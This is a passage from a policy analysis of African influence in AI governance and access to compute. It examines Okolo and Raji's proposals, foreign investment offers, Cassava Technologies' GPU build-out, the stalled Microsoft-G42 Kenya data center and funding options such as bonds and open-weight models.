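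Council of Europe membership explains who signed better than compute does. The first ten signatories in September 2024 included the United States and the EU, but also San Marino and Andorra (Eunews, 2024). Those two tiny states could sign because they belong to the Council.

By July 2025 the treaty had 16 signatories, and Okolo and Raji found none from the Global Majority. By June 2026 it had 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). At least three of the five new signatories are members of the Council, so at most two can be from Africa or Latin America. Bosnia and Herzegovina signed in December 2025, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025). Armenia followed in January 2026 and Albania in June, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database.

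The absence of African signatures by July 2025 is weak evidence that scarce compute limits Africa's voice in AI governance. The Council of Europe explains that countries from around the world can join only after the treaty takes effect, which requires five ratifications, including three by member states. An African government that had not helped draft the treaty could not have signed by then, regardless of its compute. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification in May 2026, which counts toward the five.

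The same pattern appears in other organizations. African countries had votes at UNESCO when it adopted its AI recommendation, but no African country belongs to the OECD. Egypt is the only African state that Okolo and Raji list as adhering to the OECD's AI principles. Compute was scarce in Africa in both cases, so scarcity cannot explain the difference.

Expertise may matter more once a country has a seat in negotiations. A delegation that cannot judge a technical proposal has to trust advice from other governments or from companies. A more plausible form of Okolo and Raji's argument is that scarce compute leaves a country with fewer people who have worked on advanced AI, and so fewer who can challenge a weak claim in a negotiation. They provide no evidence from actual negotiations that this has happened.

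### Remedies for missing expertise and seats

Okolo and Raji's recommendations fit this weaker version of the argument. They want governments to pay for local think tanks, policy research centers at universities and fellowships for policymakers. One of their models is the Global Center on AI Governance, which opened in South Africa in 2024 and has contributed to AI policy across the continent. They also propose regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, where local specialists could work on policy and share their conclusions in international talks.

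Money for travel and local research would help people take part. To give participants more power, Okolo and Raji propose rotating leadership, as in the G7 and G20, and regional working groups that can make decisions. They also propose regular reviews of how inclusive international bodies are, with a way for countries to complain.

Most of these measures address expertise and seats, and few would supply hardware. The main exceptions are AI development bonds and computing infrastructure that African countries would share. This emphasis makes more sense if membership rules and a shortage of specialists are more immediate obstacles to African influence than a lack of compute, as Okolo and Raji's own cases suggest. Training 20 negotiators is also much cheaper than building a data center.

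To adapt the rules to weak infrastructure, Okolo and Raji propose that working groups examine how technical standards would function in places with limited internet access. For example, if a standard required every medical AI system to send its records to a central server immediately, a rural clinic with an unreliable connection could not comply. Letting the clinic store the records and send them later could achieve the same oversight.

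Regulators would still need some compute to test AI systems for themselves. If Nigerian officials wanted to know whether a foreign model gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa, they might have to ask it thousands of questions and have Hausa-speaking doctors check the answers. They could run many open-weight models on a few GPUs, but for a closed model they would need paid access and the developer's permission. Testing takes far less compute than training, so a country could test models long before it could build a leading one.

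In a 2021 paper, Chan, Okolo and colleagues argued that including people from poorer countries in AI development can leave the distribution of power unchanged, which is a reason to doubt that seats and training are enough. They cited a study of 62 AI laboratories owned by four American companies. About 68% of the laboratories were outside the United States, but 68% of the staff were inside it. They also cited Samasource, whose workers labeled data for about $8 a day while the company made $19 million in 2019.

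Chan and colleagues suggested that governments build domestic AI industries through import substitution, which means replacing imported products with local ones. Governments would invest in education and infrastructure, fund local developers and limit foreign companies' profits. The researchers cited South Korea's success with electronics and steel but warned that such policies fail without skilled workers and a capable state. *Voice and Access in AI*, a 2024 report Okolo co-authored for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also covers participation in both AI development and governance.

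By the 2021 paper's standard, travel grants and fellowships count as inclusion, while rotating leadership and working groups with real authority would redistribute some power. Redistributing power is harder because the countries that now dominate these bodies would have to agree to it, and Okolo and Raji do not explain why those countries would.

African governments could make common rules for their own market without that agreement. Okolo and Raji say the African Union's strategy lays the foundation for a binding regional agreement. Such an agreement could require companies to test their systems in major African languages before selling them to governments across the continent. Its influence would depend on how many states enforced it and whether companies found those states' combined business worth the cost of compliance.

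## 2026: who should pay for and own African compute

In 2026 Okolo wrote about the foreign governments and companies that offer to build the compute Africa lacks. In January, in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026), she urged the United States to invest more in African-owned infrastructure. In April, in her essay for the Social Science Research Council, she advised African governments on dealing with rival investors.

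Both articles are about AI sovereignty, a country's ability to make its own choices about AI without depending on one foreign company or state. Okolo fears that a government could lose some of that ability even if it gains a data center. So she judges investors by whether they provide capacity-building: support for training, research, institutions and compute that a country can then use itself.

### What the investors offer

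| Investor | Main offer | Risk that Okolo sees |
|---|---|---|
| China | Data centers, 5G networks and power plants, including over $400 million from Huawei | Political leverage and weak protection against surveillance |
| United States | Money for electricity, networks and data centers, plus exports of American technology | Programs that end with an administration, and sales without training |
| European donors | Research, training, help with regulation and some compute | African policies that follow donors' priorities |
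| United Arab Emirates | $1 billion for AI infrastructure and services across Africa | Support for authoritarian governments |

China's offer fits the electricity problem best. Okolo cites an estimate that Chinese companies finance ten times as much new generating capacity in Africa as the United States does. The Chinese projects are in 15 countries and the American ones in three. She gives no source for Huawei's $400 million, and the note on that sentence cites an Alibaba post about its own service in South Africa. She warns that Chinese and Russian AI projects might give ministries control of data without independent audits, but she names no AI deal with such terms.

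Okolo is concerned about the Emirates because of their record outside AI. They have supplied weapons and money to autocratic leaders and paramilitary forces, particularly in Sudan, Libya and Ethiopia. They have agreed to a separate $1 billion innovation and AI hub in Ghana. Okolo dates that agreement to January 2026, but the article she cites appeared on December 19, 2025.

Okolo compares €500.5 million from the European Union with $48 million in American funding for AI capacity-building to show how far the United States has fallen behind. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The European money pays for research partnerships between African and European institutions, and she does not say how much of it concerns AI. The American total leaves out public loans and investments in data centers, including those she praises in the same article.

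### Several suppliers, one chip maker

Okolo first advises African governments to buy from several providers in different regions and to make sure the systems work together. A ministry that can move its data and software from one provider to another can refuse a bad contract. She expects many countries to follow Malaysia, which wants to work with both China and the United States.

However, different data center companies often buy the same chips. Nvidia controlled 93% of the world's GPU market in 2025, according to TechCentral (2025). A government could sign with an American, an Emirati and an African provider and still depend on Nvidia for the chips all three use, and on US permission to export them.

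That permission can change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into tiers and put most Global Majority countries in the second, where buyers needed licenses and faced quotas for advanced chips. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. Okolo mistakenly attributes the rule to the Trump administration, and she dates Trump's AI Action Plan, which promotes American AI exports, to January 2025 instead of July.

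Okolo accepts that African countries are far from making their own chips. Owning hardware still offers some protection, since a GPU in Lagos would keep working if exports stopped. Its owner would have a few years to find another supplier, whereas a foreign cloud company can cut off a customer at once.

### Cassava and Zipline

Okolo presents public investment in Cassava Technologies, the company behind the Cape Town supercomputer, as the model for American policy. The U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government agency that finances projects in poorer countries, helped fund Cassava in December 2024.

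She contrasts this with a deal the State Department announced in November 2025 with Zipline, a California company that delivers medical supplies by drone. Zipline would receive up to $150 million to expand in Africa, on condition that African governments sign contracts worth $400 million. Okolo doubts that heavily indebted governments can afford this. They would pay about $2.70 for every American dollar to help an American company grow.

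The two deals are for different things, though. A health ministry may reasonably pay for faster deliveries even if they don't help local industry. Comparing Cassava with a foreign data center company would be a better test of the benefits of African ownership.

Okolo also overstates the American share of the Cassava investment. She describes the $90 million as DFC's, invested "alongside" Google and Finnfund, a Finnish development financier. Finnfund's *Cassava Technologies receives USD 90 million equity investment* (2024) shows that $90 million was the total from all three, and that an EU guarantee supported Finnfund's $15 million share. DFC proposed to contribute up to $50 million, according to its *Public Information Summary* (2024). If it invested the full amount, Google supplied the other $25 million.

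The $300 million that Okolo calls an American investment in Africa Data Centres, a Cassava subsidiary, is a loan from the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC). The agency described it as "up to $300 million" when it paid out the first $83 million (DFC, 2022). A loan gives the lender no shares, which suits Okolo's aim of African ownership, but Africa Data Centres has to repay it even if its facilities are half empty.

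Neither sum was originally for GPUs. DFC planned its 2024 investment around as many as four data centers in Kenya, Ghana, Morocco and Nigeria, with a combined capacity of up to 20 megawatts. Cassava announced its GPU plans three months after the investment. American and European public money strengthened Cassava before it bought the chips, but that money does not deserve credit for the Cape Town machine.

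### How African is Cassava?

Okolo argues that such investments keep important AI infrastructure under African ownership and control. Cassava's founder, Strive Masiyiwa, is Zimbabwean, and the company does most of its business in Africa, but its parent is a Jersey holding company with headquarters in Britain. Condia's *Cassava Technologies Secures $90 Million, reorganises for growth* lists the earlier shareholders, who include Masiyiwa's Econet Group, South Africa's Public Investment Corporation and the African Export-Import Bank, as well as British International Investment, which the British government owns.

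The list alone does not show who controls Cassava, because control depends on votes and board seats. In any case, a regulator may care more about where the servers are than where the parent company is registered.

Expansion could reduce African ownership of Cassava. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, cites a Bloomberg report that the company is talking to investors in the United States and the Middle East. If these investors buy shares, African owners will hold a smaller part of the company. If they lend it money instead, they will have a claim on its income and perhaps on its chips.

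Cassava hopes to have 40,000 GPUs in Africa by 2030, and it is hard to see how it could do so without foreign money. TechCentral priced each GPU at $45,000 to $60,000 in 2025, so 40,000 would cost $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion, at least 20 times the 2024 investment. Boyd Chislett, a Cassava executive, says they would also need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity. Tredger (2026), in *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*, quotes him as saying that the existing Cape Town site is "not enough" and that 40,000 GPUs would be a very small part of what the United States has.

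### Who can use the GPUs

African ownership helps researchers only if they can use the machines, and Okolo's definition of capacity-building includes compute that local institutions can access. In 2025, Cassava planned to install 12,000 GPUs over three to four years, starting with 3,000 in South Africa by June. Bannier (2026) reports in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* that Cassava's Cape Town site had more than 2,000 in November 2026, about a sixth of the planned 12,000.

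The total is somewhat higher, because Cassava and Vodafone Egypt have since opened a second site. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* that the site rents GPUs to businesses and government bodies. Sites in Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco were still at the planning stage in March 2026, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*. The first machines came late, but the company has until 2028 or 2029 to meet its original schedule.

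ITWeb Brainstorm reported in December 2025 that Cassava had not announced prices, and a year later there is still no sign of a public price list. To recover the $45,000 to $60,000 cost of each GPU over four years, Cassava would have to earn at least about $940 to $1,250 a month from it, plus enough to cover electricity, buildings, staff and interest. Most of the Zindi members who paid for cloud services in 2024 could afford about $1,000 a month. They could rent a GPU for part of each month if other customers took the remaining hours, but the much larger group with no budget would need a subsidy.

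Some subsidized users may already have access. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) announced that Cassava would provide compute to several of the foundation's grantees in eight African countries. Cassava Technologies (2025) promised access to the more than 3,000 members of the South African AI Association, who include researchers and entrepreneurs, though they may have to pay for it.

TechCentral also reported that Cassava can sell spare capacity to Nvidia's cloud customers anywhere in the world. This protects the company if local demand is weak, but it also means that a busy data center in Cape Town could be doing much of its work for firms on other continents.

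Public investors could prevent this by requiring Cassava to reserve some GPU hours for African universities at a lower price. DFC's stated goals for its 2024 investment include data center capacity, jobs and renewable energy, but not access for universities. This condition would fit Okolo's argument well and would matter more to a doctoral student in Accra than the nationality of Cassava's shareholders.

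### Demand in Cape Town and Kenya

Cassava has found customers for its first machines, so Tsado and Miller's warning about empty data centers has not come true at Cassava. Bloomberg's sources said the Cape Town site was running at full capacity, and Vinay Hiralall of Liquid C2, another Cassava business, told Bannier that the company's sites had filled sooner than it expected.

A site with 2,000 GPUs is much easier to fill than the $1 billion data center that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya. Construction had not begun when Okolo wrote in January, although the companies had intended to open the center in May 2026. President Ruto later blamed the delay on a lack of electricity. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) gave another reason. The companies had asked Kenya's government to pay for a certain amount of computing capacity every year, and the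 talks broke down when it would not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted.

Both reasons could be true, since a data center needs customers as well as electricity. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, Kenyan businesses alone would not buy enough computing to justify a $1 billion site.

The companies have not formally canceled it. Quartz (2026) reported in May that John Tanui, a senior official in Kenya's information ministry, considered the project active and the talks unfinished. But in September, Whitehead (2026) called it Microsoft's "most stalled African project" in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*. As of early December, there is no sign that work has started.

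Okolo compares Microsoft, whose shareholders expect a return, with China, which she says accepts slower returns to serve its long-term interests. Her evidence for China's speed comes from dams, ports, railways and roads, so it does not show that China would build a large AI data center for customers who cannot yet pay. An African owner would face the same difficulty as Microsoft unless a government covered its losses.

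Local AI startups cannot fill many large data centers. Okolo reports that African AI companies raised $14 million in the third quarter of 2025. At TechCentral's prices, all of that money would have bought about 230 to 310 GPUs. Banks, telecom companies, governments and foreign clients will probably have to pay for most of the capacity. Cassava adds machines as customers arrive, which is slower than building one huge data center but puts less public money at risk.

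Okolo's advice to use several suppliers is also harder to follow in small markets. If Kenya cannot promise enough business to one large provider, splitting that business among three would make each harder to finance.

### Sharing between countries

Regional sharing could ease that problem. In 2023 Okolo asked governments to invest in their own cloud infrastructure, and in April 2026 she recommended "collective approaches" to compute. Ten countries that each need 200 GPUs could fill a site the size of Cape Town's, even if none could justify building one alone.

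They would first have to agree on where to put it. The host would gain jobs, tax revenue and legal authority over the servers, while the other countries would send money and sensitive data abroad. They would also need a rule, which Okolo does not propose, for dividing time on the machines when demand exceeds supply.

South Africa already has a public supercomputing facility, the Centre for High Performance Computing. Before building a new facility, governments could find out how much time researchers from neighboring countries get there, who pays for it and how long they wait. If foreign users get only the time South Africans leave over, a regional center would need guaranteed shares of computing time.

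Universities could also build small systems of their own. The University of Cape Town is leading a compute project for higher education and plans to publish a toolkit so that other African universities can copy it. The project is expected to generate 220 to 240 megawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year, an average of about 26 kilowatts. That would run about ten GPUs, based on Chislett's estimate of 100 megawatts for 40,000. Ten GPUs are enough for teaching students and adapting small models, and a university that owns them does not have to negotiate with its neighbors.

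### Bonds and funding that survives elections

In their January chapter, Okolo and Raji propose AI development bonds. A bond is a loan that a government or development bank takes from many investors and repays with interest. The bonds could raise a large sum quickly without giving any investor a share of the data center.

GPUs are a poor match for long-term debt. Suppose a government borrows $100 million for ten years at 9% interest. It pays $9 million a year in interest, then repays the $100 million at the end. If its GPUs are out of date after five years, it spends the next five paying for machines that few people want to use. Bonds make more sense for power lines, buildings and fiber, which last for decades. Okolo warned in April that foreign partnerships can lead to "unsustainable debt", and many African governments already struggle with their debts.

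Grants avoid debt, but donors can withdraw them. The Trump administration closed the U.S. Agency for International Development, which had run many of America's digital programs abroad. Okolo therefore calls for partnerships that last several decades and for funding that survives elections. European money has been unreliable too. Britain and its partners pledged £80 million in 2023 for AI in sub-Saharan Africa, and Okolo has found few updates since. She thinks Britain's change of government in 2024 is the most likely reason.

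Okolo does not explain how one government could commit its successors to decades of spending. The Cassava deals suggest that loans and investments could partly solve this problem. DFC made its loan and its investment under the Biden administration, and Okolo describes the loan as still in place a year into Trump's second term. A new administration can cut next year's grants more easily than it can recover money from a signed contract. But these contracts work for companies that can repay a loan or sell shares, and a university laboratory or a regulator's training program usually can do neither.

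### Small open-weight models in the meantime

Because data centers take a long time to build, Okolo also wants the United States to require American companies to export more small, high-quality models that researchers in Global Majority countries can adapt. She calls these models open-source, though in practice most would be open-weight.

The best open-weight models are now nearly as good as the best closed ones, so a researcher who can run an open-weight model gives up little by avoiding closed systems.

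Most African researchers cannot run the strongest open-weight models, which are generally very large and need several powerful GPUs. The small models that Okolo recommends run on cheaper machines but are less capable. They are useful for narrow tasks such as translating clinic leaflets, and they let students learn how to adapt a model, but they do not replace the data centers.

An export requirement would also add little by itself, since people in most countries can already download open-weight models. African researchers more often lack models that work well in their languages. The United States could help by paying for the data and testing needed to develop them.

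Okolo worries that African researchers increasingly use the Chinese company DeepSeek's models because these cost less than American ones. This is a commercial and diplomatic problem for the United States. A good Chinese open-weight model can be as useful to a laboratory in Nairobi as an American one, and neither developer can take back a copy the laboratory has saved. The laboratory would still need to check how either model handles political subjects and local languages.

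In October 2026 Cassava announced something close to Okolo's proposal, though no government required it. Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* describes hosting Nvidia's open Nemotron models locally and offering them as a managed service. Cassava's customers do not need their own GPUs, but they depend on Nvidia for both the chips and the model.
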